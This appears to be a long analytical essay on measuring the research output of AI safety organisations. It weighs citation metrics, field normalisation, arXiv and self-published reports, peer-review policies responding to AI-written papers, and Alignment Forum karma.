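The h-index favours old and prolific groups. It can never exceed the number of papers, so an organisation that has written five will score at most 5, however influential they are. It never falls, and Hirsch expected it to grow roughly in proportion to the length of a career. It also varies by subject. *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research valid across disciplines* points out that the top ten physicists and the top ten biologists have very different scores, and that comparisons are hard even within theoretical physics. MATS's advertised h-index of 59 is therefore difficult to compare with that of a small theory group.

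Fractional counting deals with shared authorship. If an organisation supplied a_p of the n_p authors of paper *p*, and the paper has c_p citations, then

papers credited = the sum of a_p / n_p over all papers,

citations credited = the sum of (a_p / n_p) × c_p over all papers.

Under fractional counting, an organisation with two of a paper's four authors gets credit for half the paper and half its citations, while full counting credits each organisation with the whole paper and all its citations. In Strauss and colleagues' dataset, switching to fractional counting reduces paper and citation counts by around two-fifths. The choice matters for organisations such as MATS, which share papers with their mentors' employers. But fractional counting is somewhat arbitrary, since it gives the person who had the idea the same share as someone who ran one experiment.

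### Adjusting for the field

Researchers in some subjects write more papers, with longer reference lists, than researchers in others. A field-normalised citation score corrects for this by dividing a paper's citations by an expected number:

score = c / e,

where *c* is the paper's citations and *e* is the average for papers of the same field, year and type. A score of 1 means that the paper has the average number of citations for its kind. For an organisation, analysts usually take the mean of its papers' scores.

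In a hypothetical example, a paper on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions, has 12 citations, and a paper from the same year on training language models has 90. If philosophy papers from that year average 4 citations and language model papers average 60, dividing each count by its field's average gives 12 / 4 = 3.0 for the decision theory paper and 90 / 60 = 1.5 for the language model paper. This reverses their ranking by raw citation count.

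The reversal depends on classifying the first paper as philosophy. Decision theory is also part of economics, and a safety organisation might post the paper in an AI category.

| Reference field (hypothetical average) | Decision theory paper (12 citations) | Language model paper (90 citations) |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy (4) | 3.0 | |
| Economic theory (8) | 1.5 | |
| Language models (60) | | 1.5 |
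| All of AI (20) | 0.6 | 4.5 |

The decision theory paper scores the same as the language model paper if its reference field is economics. If both papers are classed as AI, the decision theory paper falls below average and the language model paper scores more than seven times as high. The papers and their readers are the same in both cases. Even an honest evaluator has to choose a field, and one who wanted a particular paper to win could choose the field that produced that result.

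Using a narrower field creates another problem, because averages in small groups are unstable. Suppose that the decision theory paper belongs to a specialism with five papers that year, and that the other four have 3, 2, 2 and 1 citations. The average is 4 and the paper again scores 3.0. If the least-cited paper then gains 60 citations, the average rises to 16 and the score drops to 0.75. A broad field, however, mixes areas with different citation habits. This is true even of "AI". Li and colleagues compared 106,622 papers from leading conferences in five areas of AI and found clear differences in citation impact, with computer vision ahead.

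Normalised scores also depend on the choice of database. Borrego and Urbano describe a study in which researchers calculated these scores for about 335,000 articles from 48 German universities, using OpenAlex and three commercial databases. The scores generally agreed for single articles but differed significantly when broken down by university and subject.

Normalisation also doesn't measure how much the field matters. The philosophy paper's score of 3.0 means that it stands out among philosophy papers. A funder who thinks decision theory has no bearing on AI risk has no reason to be impressed by that score, but one who thinks decision theory is essential might support a paper that scores 0.6.

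### What a citation can mean

Researchers cite a paper when they use its method, compare their results with it or reject its conclusions. Often they only mention it in an introduction to show that a topic exists. Cohan, Ammar and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications*, labelled 11,020 citations from computer science and medicine by purpose. About 58% gave background, 29% referred to a method or other resource that the citing researchers used, and 13% compared results. The typical citation therefore shows that somebody knew about the paper, but not that they built on it.

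Critical citations seem to be uncommon. Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015), in *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*, examined citations in 15,731 articles from an immunology journal and classed about 2.4% of those citations as negative. Criticism may be more common in a young field that disagrees about fundamentals, but it would have to be many times more common to explain a high citation count.

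Safety research has an additional difficulty, because a technique that makes a system easier to control often makes it more useful too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed a central problem in alignment. People can often recognise the behaviour they want without being able to write it as a formula, and a machine that pursues a poor formula may do something nobody intended. Christiano and colleagues had people watch pairs of short video clips of an agent and choose the better one. They fitted a model to predict these choices, trained the agent to behave in ways the model rated highly, and repeated the process with new comparisons. With about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

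OpenAI later applied the same approach to language models, first for summarising text and then for following instructions, and it became a standard part of making a chatbot. Thousands of papers have cited the 2017 work. Some study whether human feedback will still work when a system knows more than its supervisors. Others are about making chatbots that users prefer, or cite the work as a reference for a standard training method. Strauss and colleagues list the paper among the alignment research that helped bring OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to prominence. Its citation count is good evidence of influence but does not measure how much of that influence made AI safer.

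Sorting the citing papers by purpose would help, but many would be hard to classify, since training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that researchers needed a simple method that worked before they could study its harder failures. A critic who thinks the method mainly sped up commercial AI could accept every citation as real and still consider the paper's effect negative.

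The same ambiguity affects academic surveys. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them found through Web of Science and Scopus, and used citation counts to choose representative contributions for each kind of risk. One choice for the risk that people lack control over a system was OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, which is a reasonable example of control research and also a direct precursor of ChatGPT. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their review leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so foundational work that appeared only there could not have been chosen.

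### A few papers hold most of the citations

Citations are very unevenly distributed, so an organisation's total or average can depend on one paper. Strauss and colleagues found that their dataset had omitted that instruction-following paper, which has about 13,000 citations. They had credited OpenAI with 17,709 citations for the equivalent of 64 papers, an average of 278. Including the missing paper would raise the total to about 30,700 and the average to about 470.

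Errors in attribution can be just as large. OpenAlex credited OpenAI with a 2017 journal version of the paper on AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, because one of its authors had joined OpenAI by then. That version had 18,199 citations. Cottier and colleagues noticed the mistake and removed the paper, but an automated comparison would have kept it.

Uneven distributions also make it easy to see causes that don't exist. In *Eleven Years of BRACIS*, papers with code or data seemed to receive more citations, as did papers with industry co-authors. Both advantages disappeared when the analysis excluded a few extreme cases. Papers with preprints kept their advantage, although researchers who post preprints may differ from those who don't. Someone who judges a safety organisation by its average citation count should therefore also ask for the median and for the total without its best-known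 paper.

### Companies and universities

Strauss and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure who has influence in this area. Their comparison covers papers from January 2020 to March 2025. They filled in citation counts from Google Scholar and applied fractional counting, then used keyword searches and a language model to pick out the papers on safety and reliability.

| Generative AI research, fractional counts | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
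|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the universities, but only Google DeepMind also leads them in number of papers. After allowing for topic, Strauss and colleagues estimate that a company paper has up to about a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with 1% or 2% for a university paper, so choice of topic alone does not explain the companies' citation advantage.

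Better research is one possible explanation. But companies also build the models that other researchers study, and a researcher who tests a company's model will usually cite the paper describing it. The comparison also does not adjust for publication date, and older papers have had longer to collect citations. Strauss and colleagues add that universities often develop the basic ideas that companies later refine, in which case the refinement may get most of the credit.

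Companies also decide which results outsiders see. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that from around 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start. A company that releases only its most impressive or least embarrassing work will have a higher average citation count than a university whose students publish nearly everything. The company's unpublished safety work will receive no citations, even if it matters a great deal internally.

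### Separate research communities

How often a paper is cited depends on how many people are writing about related questions and whether they read each other's work. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how separate research on AI safety is from research on AI ethics, which deals with matters such as bias and accountability. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model, in that order, to narrow these to 6,442. They labelled each paper as safety, ethics or mixed according to its keywords. They then took the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers and linked co-authors in a network.

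In this network, 83.1% of links join people in the same community. Among links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% are to another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics is 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the communities counts only once in the overall total but appears in both groups' own totals. The three percentages are exactly consistent with one another if the calculation covers only people labelled as safety or ethics. That would leave out the mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network and are the most likely to connect the two sides. On the same assumption, about 51% of links would fall within a community if researchers chose partners without regard to the labels. The separation is therefore real, though the 83.1% figure may exaggerate it.

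Roytburg and Miller's conclusion that contact between the safety and ethics communities depends on a small elite is weaker than it first appears. They report that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities, but the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from a few very prolific authors in the network. Their measure of distance is more informative. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

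Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship because they considered citations a noisy sign of intellectual influence. Their study cannot show whether safety researchers cite ethics papers, and people can read and use work by others with whom they never write. If citations do stay mostly inside a community, though, simple arithmetic shows what happens to the counts. The average number of citations that earlier papers receive is

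r × (number of later papers / number of earlier papers),

where *r* is the number of earlier papers that each later paper cites. Take two hypothetical communities that each published 100 papers last year and whose new papers each cite ten of them. If the first community publishes 100 papers this year, last year's papers will gain ten citations each on average. If the second publishes 300, the average will be thirty. The papers in the second community need not be any better, because the difference comes entirely from growth.

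Silva and Oduro counted conference papers and found that agent foundations barely grew while AI safety as a whole expanded enormously. A paper can't receive more citations from within its research community than the number of later papers that community produces. So even a theorem that everyone in agent foundations used would have a modest citation count unless researchers elsewhere took it up, which can take many years for novel work.

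### When citations become the target

These problems would exist even if researchers never thought about their citation counts. Goodhart's law describes a further problem, which is that a measure stops tracking what it is meant to measure once people aim at it. The most blatant way to raise a count is to fake citations. Borrego and Urbano describe a study of three journals from one publisher in which at least 9% of the references in the electronic records did not appear in the articles themselves. Databases copied these records and counted the invented citations. AI-written papers, which take little effort to produce, are another way to generate citations in bulk.

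Critics in AI safety worry more about honest researchers who choose their projects with the count in mind. Suppose a researcher has a two-year contract and needs papers and citations to get the next one. A project on current models is attractive because the models already exist and experiments can produce results within months, while a new theory of agency might produce nothing to submit before the contract ends. A popular topic is safer than a neglected one because more people will write papers that could cite the result. Splitting the result across two papers can also raise the citation total. If 40 later papers build on the result, a single paper might receive 40 citations, while two papers that each contain half of it might receive 30 each, for a total of 60. Researchers who work this way then get the jobs, train students and sit on the committees that choose the next generation.

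One commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that because academics must publish, they concentrate on current machine learning systems and on subproblems they can solve quickly, and neglect the central difficulties of alignment. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, another post on that forum, says that academics often ask whether an idea would make a publishable and popular paper before they consider its effect on safety. This claim is based on the author's personal experience in academia, which doesn't show how common the habit is.

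In the strong version of the critique, anyone who resists the pressure loses funding and eventually leaves. In the weaker version, the pressure distorts the average project, but some people keep working on what they think matters. Evidence from other sciences better supports the weaker version.

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, showed with a simulation that research standards can fall without anyone cheating or intending it. In the simulation, laboratories that put more effort into each study make fewer errors but publish less, and the laboratories that publish most are the most likely to have their methods copied. Over many generations, effort declines and false findings become more common. Making laboratories repeat one another's studies slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Smaldino and McElreath also reviewed about fifty years of research on statistical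 power, which is the chance that a study will detect a real effect. In the social and behavioural sciences, the average power to detect a small effect was 24% and had not improved, despite decades of complaints about low power.

This supports the last step of the critique, in which successful habits spread through hiring and training. But the simulated laboratories compete on the number of papers, and their findings become less accurate. The simulation does not cover the main complaint in AI safety, which is that researchers move to less important topics.

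*Incentives and creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) comes closer to answering that question. It compares biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which supports people for several years and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on shorter government grants tied to specific projects. The institute's scientists explored new topics more and produced many more highly cited papers, along with more failures. The institute chose its scientists for their promise, and matching on past achievements may not fully correct for this. Still, the study suggests that frequent evaluation discourages ambitious work, and that citations can reveal the benefits of ambition if evaluators wait long enough. The second finding is a reason not to abandon citations altogether.

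When countries reward publications or citations, researchers clearly respond, but their work does not always get worse. After Italy began to use citation measures in academic promotions, Italian researchers directed a growing share of their citations to other Italians. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, found no comparable rise in similar countries and thought strategic citing was the most likely cause. The standard example of paying for quantity is Australia, where Linda Butler (2003) concluded that a funding formula based on publication counts had led academics to publish more papers with less impact. But when van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017) repeated the analysis with data covering a longer period in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, they found that both output and impact had risen.

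Nobody has compared what AI safety researchers choose to study with and without pressure for citations. Conference papers cluster in a few subfields, which fits the critique but also fits the simpler explanation that language models became important and easy to study. Company researchers provide a partial test because their jobs depend less on academic citations. Strauss and colleagues found that company research concentrates heavily on alignment training and pre-release testing, and they attribute this largely to commercial incentives and concern about existential risk. If researchers who need citations less also favour current models, citation targets cannot be the only cause of the clustering.

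### The reply that papers force concrete progress

*The role of academia in AI Safety* defends publishing on the grounds that alignment needs well-defined problems and that writing papers forces people to state a problem precisely, propose a solution and submit it to criticism. Without this discipline, researchers risk "building castles in the air". In the discussion, the post's author accepted that some researchers would aim at the measure, but thought a little of this would leave the field "closer to the optimum" than it was in 2022, when it could hardly measure its progress.

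Critics answered that the hardest part of alignment is finding the right problem. If researchers simplify alignment into something an academic can finish in a year, they may remove whatever made it difficult, and solving the simple version could create false confidence. One commenter suspected that anyone who could divide the problem usefully would already have done most of the work. The defender replied that people always solve complicated problems by breaking them up, and that breakthroughs come from understanding a problem in detail.

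Both sides cited interpretability research. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes noted that much of the progress in explaining networks by their internal mechanisms had come from Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic, outside academia. The defender pointed out that SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions, came from universities. These examples are better evidence of where good researchers work than of what citations measure, since Olah's group also published detailed, concrete results. They do suggest that the reply is strongest where people already agree on what would count as an answer. In foundational work, where they often don't, demanding a finished paper could expose an empty idea or lead researchers to abandon a good one too early, and a citation count cannot show which happened.

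### Citations as a proxy for impact

Some people who want to compare safety organisations defend citations on practical grounds. A paper usually has to reach other researchers before it can reduce any risk, and citations are a public, easily collected sign that it has. Unless a paper's authors take the findings directly to decision-makers, there may be little other evidence that anyone has engaged with it. People who hold this view especially value citations from machine learning researchers outside the safety community, because safety organisations often aim to persuade those researchers to take safety seriously.

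Citation measures do partly agree with expert judgement, despite the objections above. *The Rise and Rise of Citation Analysis*, a 2007 overview, reports that studies found a positive correlation between the h-index and peers' assessments of research, though it advises caution. In *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF*, Traag and Waltman (2019) compared citation measures with the grades that panels of academics gave university research in a national exercise. They argued that the comparison should be made between whole institutions, where errors about single papers partly cancel out. At that level, the measures agreed fairly well with the panels in physics, clinical medicine and public health.

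Those are large, established fields whose researchers publish in places that the databases cover. AI safety organisations are small, work on different problems from one another and publish partly on websites and forums. The proxy is therefore most defensible for comparing papers on the same topic, of similar age and for the same readers, such as two papers from the same year on attacking chatbots. It is less defensible for comparing a decision theory group with a company's alignment team.

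The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which came out of a 2012 meeting of scientists and editors, gives similar advice. It advises institutions not to use journal-based measures, such as a journal's average citations, as a substitute for judging individual articles or in decisions about hiring, promotion and funding. The same reasoning applies to treating publication at NeurIPS as a grade for a paper. DORA also asks funders to state their criteria, to give a paper's content more weight than publication metrics, and to consider other outputs such as datasets and software. For a safety organisation, such outputs might include a test that companies run on new models.

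The Leiden Manifesto, which Hicks, Wouters and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2015, accepts that evaluators will use numbers and sets out ten principles for using them. Numbers should support expert judgement, and evaluators should account for differences between fields. They should also avoid false precision, so a small difference between two h-indices should not decide a grant. The people under evaluation should be able to check the data. Such a check would have exposed Anthropic's absence from OpenAlex and the AlexNet error at once. Evaluators should also measure performance against an organisation's own mission. A group that aims to draw academics into safety research should expect citations from them, but one that wants three companies to change how they test their models could succeed completely with hardly any, so a funder would have to ask the companies whether they had changed.

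## arXiv preprints, self-published reports and paper counts

An organisation has much more control over how many preprints and reports it publishes than over conference acceptances, which reviewers decide, or citations, which come from other researchers. arXiv's checks on preprints are lighter than peer review, and an organisation can publish reports on its own website without anyone's permission.

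### What arXiv checks

arXiv holds more than 2.4 million papers from physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields, according to Maruccia (2026). First-time contributors need an endorsement from an established researcher, as ETV Bharat (2026) reports. The endorser vouches that the newcomer's work belongs in the subject, and arXiv does not expect endorsers to check proofs or data. Volunteer moderators then look at whether the submission is a scholarly paper and whether the authors have put it in the right category. They don't rerun experiments or decide whether a result matters. A paper with a false theorem can pass if it looks like ordinary mathematics.

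Since October 2025, arXiv has required computer science reviews, which survey other people's research, and position papers, which argue for a view, to be peer reviewed and accepted by a journal or conference before submission (*Attention Authors*, 2025). Authors must supply proof, and The Decoder reports that arXiv will probably reject papers without it. AI had made these papers quick to write, and its volunteer moderators were struggling to keep up. In a statement quoted by 404 Media, arXiv complained that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

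The rule matters for AI safety because much of the field's conceptual work is argument. A researcher might explain why a proposed way of supervising AI systems would fail, without offering a theorem or experiment. If arXiv's moderators class this as a position paper, it can't be posted there until a journal or conference accepts it, and the organisation's arXiv count stays lower until then even though the research is finished. The Stanford Digital Repository invites Stanford authors to deposit such papers there and get a DOI, a permanent identifier, immediately. Researchers elsewhere can use an open repository such as Zenodo, and some may have to, since the Alignment Journal requires a preprint before it considers a manuscript. A count that covers only arXiv will miss papers posted in these other repositories.

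In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who post AI-generated text that they clearly have not checked. The evidence might be an invented reference or a leftover chatbot remark such as "here is a summary". A moderator flags the paper, a section chair has to confirm the evidence, and the authors can appeal. After the ban, they must get each new paper accepted by a peer-reviewed venue before posting it on arXiv. arXiv still permits AI-assisted writing, but holds every author responsible for the whole paper. The threat of a ban gives authors a reason to proofread, but does little to prevent wrong conclusions in papers with genuine references.

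### What a preprint adds to a forum post

Forum writers can edit their posts at any time, and most readers see only the latest text. arXiv keeps each dated version of a paper under one identifier, so a critic can cite the exact wording of a claim and see when the authors changed it. Citation databases are also more likely to pick up a preprint than a forum post, and other researchers can cite it in the usual form without explaining to a reviewer why they are citing a website.

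These advantages help anyone who wants to find or answer an argument, but they come from the format. If an organisation turned ten old forum posts into ten preprints, its list of papers would grow by ten without any new research. A database may also count the same work twice if it fails to merge a preprint with its later versions.

### Research on an organisation's own website

Some of the best-known safety research first appears on the website of the organisation that did it. Anthropic has published many of its interpretability papers on a site it runs for them. These papers are often very long, with interactive diagrams, and would not fit into the nine pages of a conference paper.

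Outsiders sometimes check this work closely. Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, with comments it had invited from outside researchers. One commenter, from Redwood Research, reported reproducing many of the experiments, which is more than a conference reviewer normally does. But Anthropic chose whom to invite, and the experiments used tiny networks that anyone could train. Outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's measurements of the inside of its Claude models, because the company does not make those models downloadable. They can try the same method on downloadable models, but if it fails there, they won't know whether the method is unreliable or the models differ.

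After OpenAI published a set of mathematical write-ups in October 2026 without formal peer review, volunteer mathematicians set up a shared online project to annotate and revise them. Torres (2026), in *No. 031* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, mentions incomplete citations and unclear proofs among the faults that the project is meant to fix. Experts will volunteer their time to check a famous result, but a routine report from a small safety nonprofit may never have a careful reader outside the organisation, and a list of publications doesn't show which work has been checked.

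### The dispute over METR's time horizons

METR's reports on "time horizons" are among the most widely quoted self-published work in AI safety. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and runs AI models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The result depends on decisions that an outside expert might question, such as which tasks to include and whom to time.

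In May 2026 a critic in the effective altruism community argued that organisations like METR should pay outside experts to review their work. The critic wrote that expert review of the research proposal might have prevented some avoidable errors, and that review of the draft could have led to a franker account in the paper of its remaining errors and limitations. The critic also thought that weak research damages an organisation's credibility with the officials and sceptical experts it hopes to persuade. The post did not specify the errors, so it is hard to judge whether a reviewer would have caught them. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that extra reviewers help but are unreliable.

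Journal review also takes time. An academic mathematician who agreed with the critic's general point said that journals usually allow 60 to 90 days for each review, and that the whole process tends to take at least six months. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon of the best models would more than triple during a six-month review, so estimates submitted to a journal would be badly out of date by the time they were published.

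This is a good reason not to hold back every new estimate, but it applies less strongly to the method, much of which METR can reuse from one model to the next. Experts could review the choice of tasks and the human timings once, while METR continued to publish results. METR released data and analysis code with its first time-horizon paper in 2025, so outsiders can already redo the statistics. Redoing the human timings would mean hiring skilled people again, so a review of the proposal could help most by catching mistakes in that part before the work begins.

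### A pilot study of independent verification

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) tried to measure how often alignment papers come with checks by outsiders. The registered plan is to have two people code at least 30 papers. So far Navaie has reported a pilot, coding ten papers alone. Four of the papers are about training with human feedback, three about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about interpretability and one about robustness.

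| What Navaie looked for | Papers (of 10) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Independent verification | 0 | 0–27.8% |
| Explicit discussion of remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |

None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Navaie concludes that the practice "cannot be common" in alignment research. The upper limit of 27.8% comes from a standard formula, the Wilson interval, which takes a simple form when a sample of *n* papers contains no positive cases:

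upper limit = z² / (n + z²),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With ten papers, this is 3.84 / 13.84, or 27.8%.

So the pilot is fairly good evidence that most alignment papers do not report independent verification, but it can't show that hardly any do. If one paper in five reported it, a random sample of ten would still contain none about 11% of the time. Even if Navaie coded 30 papers and again found none, the upper limit on the share that do would only fall to about 11%.

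The interval also accounts only for sampling error. A second coder might have classified some papers differently, and the pilot gives no estimate of how often. A more basic problem is that a paper can cite only checks done before it was finished. *Toy Models of Superposition* would presumably pass, because Anthropic printed Redwood's comment with it, but a paper that three other teams replicated the following year would fail. Navaie's measure is therefore better evidence of whether authors arrange checks in advance than of whether anyone ever verifies their work.

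The pilot also did not include ordinary machine learning papers for comparison. Navaie says that independent replication is uncommon there too, so alignment research may be no worse than other machine learning research. Navaie argues that it still needs a higher standard, because an undetected error in a safety claim could be catastrophic. Elsewhere Navaie describes the pilot as indicative and says that it does not support claims about the whole field. The pilot covered ten papers, so this description is more accurate than "cannot be common".

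### Why paper counts are losing their value

A paper used to take skilled people weeks or months, so a long publication list at least showed that an organisation had employed competent researchers for some time. AI has weakened that connection. *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us*, an essay by a former associate editor of the journal *Security Studies*, reports that submissions there doubled or tripled and that the editor-in-chief rejected 75% of them without review. The journal could manage this because the bad AI-written papers were easy to spot.

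The essay focuses more on competent papers. The political scientist Andy Hall had an AI agent replicate and extend one of Hall's studies in about an hour, and expects that a single academic will be able to write thousands of empirical papers a year. Hall singled out survey experiments and experiments on language models. Much of applied safety research consists of the latter, so its paper counts may inflate especially fast.

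Peer review slows this inflation but doesn't stop it. At the acceptance rates in Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation, forty papers from the bottom half of submissions would get two acceptances on average, almost as many as three very good papers would.

Conferences have responded by limiting submissions. ICLR now limits each author to 20 papers, a number it says fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the year before. Many of those authors had acceptance rates well below average, and none had more than 20 papers accepted. The organisers found it hard to imagine contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but kept the limit high partly to protect junior members of large research groups, who may not control which papers their supervisors join. They also concede that their stricter limit for newcomers could tempt established researchers to lend their names to work they had no part in. This would raise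 those researchers' paper counts.

### STOC's experiment

*Explaining the New Policies*, published by STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that people can now use AI to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. It cites SODA, another theory conference, which received 50% more submissions for 2027 than for 2026, and ICLR, where submissions tripled to 60,000.

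STOC 2027 limits each author to five submissions. It no longer hides authors' names from reviewers, and it makes the submitted papers public. The organisers want people to stand behind their work and to submit finished papers rather than drafts. Making the papers public also lets reviewers use AI models without breaching confidentiality. Authors may use AI too, but must disclose any substantial use.

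They must also submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the problem, the results and the main ideas of the proofs. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI-made slides but require a human author to give the talk on camera. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. The video tests whether an author understands the work, which a paper count cannot show, but not who had the idea. An author could give an excellent talk after carefully studying an AI-generated proof, and a nervous speaker might present an original theorem badly.

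STOC received about 800 submissions for each of its two previous conferences and expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027. Its public list has 1,665. The limit of five per author may have kept the number from rising further, but it didn't prevent a doubling, because submissions can still grow with the number of authors. STOC also requires every paper to be on arXiv before the submission deadline, so a theory group's preprint count will now include all its STOC submissions, even those that reviewers reject.

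### Three works per candidate

University departments face the same problem when they hire. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) quotes guidelines from a group of theory faculty who want committees to put quality before quantity. They would have a committee consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three from then on, which the candidate would choose. The committee would also test the candidate's understanding of these works more thoroughly, for example through a blackboard talk or a longer technical interview.

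Fortnow points out that people were counting papers before AI. Students and young professors were already splitting their work into the smallest pieces that a conference would accept, and Fortnow repeats a joke that "Deans can't read but they can count." AI also makes it harder to work out what the author did. Authors can disclose their use of AI, but Fortnow expects them to word these disclosures carefully or even misleadingly once committees judge them on what they disclose. A committee may also end up rewarding candidates who could afford more expensive models.

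Under the three-work limit, a candidate gains nothing by listing a fourth recent paper, but writing more still helps because someone with thirty papers can pick the best three. The cut-off date also favours people who had a long record before July 2026 over students who are just starting. These distortions seem smaller than those of an open-ended count, provided the committee reads the work it asks for. When Fortnow chaired a department, candidates had to upload a single paper, and Fortnow is not sure that someone always read it.

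Other mathematicians want committees to change what they reward as well as how much of it they consider. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a mathematics student, urges departments to say in this year's job advertisements which activities they think will stay valuable as AI improves, and to give those activities a lot of weight. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarises a meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends credit for work on large collaborations and a wider range of publication formats, including databases and exposition. It says the changes may mean more work for faculty, at least for a while.

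A funder could apply the three-work limit to safety organisations, so that a nonprofit with five researchers and a company team with fifty would each submit three recent works in any format. The company would have more to choose from, but the nonprofit would no longer lose just because its list was shorter, and a report on its website would be read as carefully as a conference paper. The funder would need people able to read all six works properly, which takes far longer than looking up two publication totals.

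## Alignment Forum posts, karma and the case against publishing only on forums

A funder who asks a safety organisation for its three best recent works may well receive an Alignment Forum post. No conference will have accepted the post, and citation databases may not list it. The funder can look at the post's karma, a score based on readers' votes, and at any comments.

### Who may post

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share a database, and every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong. Anyone can submit posts to LessWrong, though its moderators may reject those by new users. A post appears on the Alignment Forum only if its author is a member or if a member or administrator promotes it.

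According to *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, part of a 2021 AI Alignment Forum FAQ, the forum still had about 50 to 100 members, and its administrators planned to add new ones slowly. Working on alignment professionally, even very well, is not enough to qualify. The administrators usually offer membership only once several members are excited about someone's work. Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit posts directly, though a decision may take a few days.

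Alignment Forum members can promote other people's posts, so their role is closer to an editor's than an author's. An administrator explained this in the comments on *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* (2021), a complaint by a rejected applicant, and added that most people with posts on the forum are not members and that a few members do almost all the promoting. The number of Alignment Forum posts under a researcher's name therefore depends partly on whether those few people noticed the work. One LessWrong user found the selection of their own posts haphazard and worried that visitors would take it for a fair sample of their alignment research.

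### How votes become karma

A post's karma is a weighted sum of its votes:

karma = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + sₙwₙ,

where *s* is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, and *w* is the weight of that vote. Readers can cast an ordinary vote or a strong one. The weight depends on this choice and on the voter's own karma, which is the total that their posts and comments have earned. A guide by jimrandomh and other LessWrong users gives the scale, from which these rows come:

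| Voter's own karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

A post with 30 points might have 30 ordinary upvotes from newcomers, three strong upvotes from people with 25,000 karma each, or many upvotes and downvotes that mostly cancelled out. Readers can see the number of votes by hovering over the score, but a funder who copies scores into a spreadsheet will lose that information.

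LessWrong weights votes by karma so that people who have earned the community's trust have more influence than new users. This is somewhat circular, since users earn voting power by writing things that people with voting power like. Voting power rises slowly with karma, which limits the effect. A strong vote from someone with 500,000 karma counts less than three times as much as one from someone with 1,000.

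Critics of a similar system on the Effective Altruism Forum think this limit is too loose. *Revisiting the karma system* reports that its author had a strong vote worth five points after writing fewer than a dozen posts, and raises the concern that a small group could decide which discussions everyone else sees. The problem is worse for comments, where so few people vote that one or two strong votes can determine the score. After LessWrong introduced strong votes, one user noticed that each comment began with an automatic strong upvote from its own author. A typical comment's score therefore depended more on who wrote it than on what other people thought of it.

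Alignment Forum posts carry a second score, marked with the Greek letter omega, which counts only the votes of people entitled to vote on that forum. It reflects the opinion of established alignment researchers better than the LessWrong score does, but far fewer people contribute to it.

### What karma registers

LessWrong asks users to upvote a post if they want to see more like it. Someone might upvote an original, clearly written argument that they think is wrong, or ignore a correct proof because they cannot follow it. For comments, LessWrong has tried to separate agreement from wanting to see more by adding a second vote for agreement. High karma is good evidence that a post interested the site's users.

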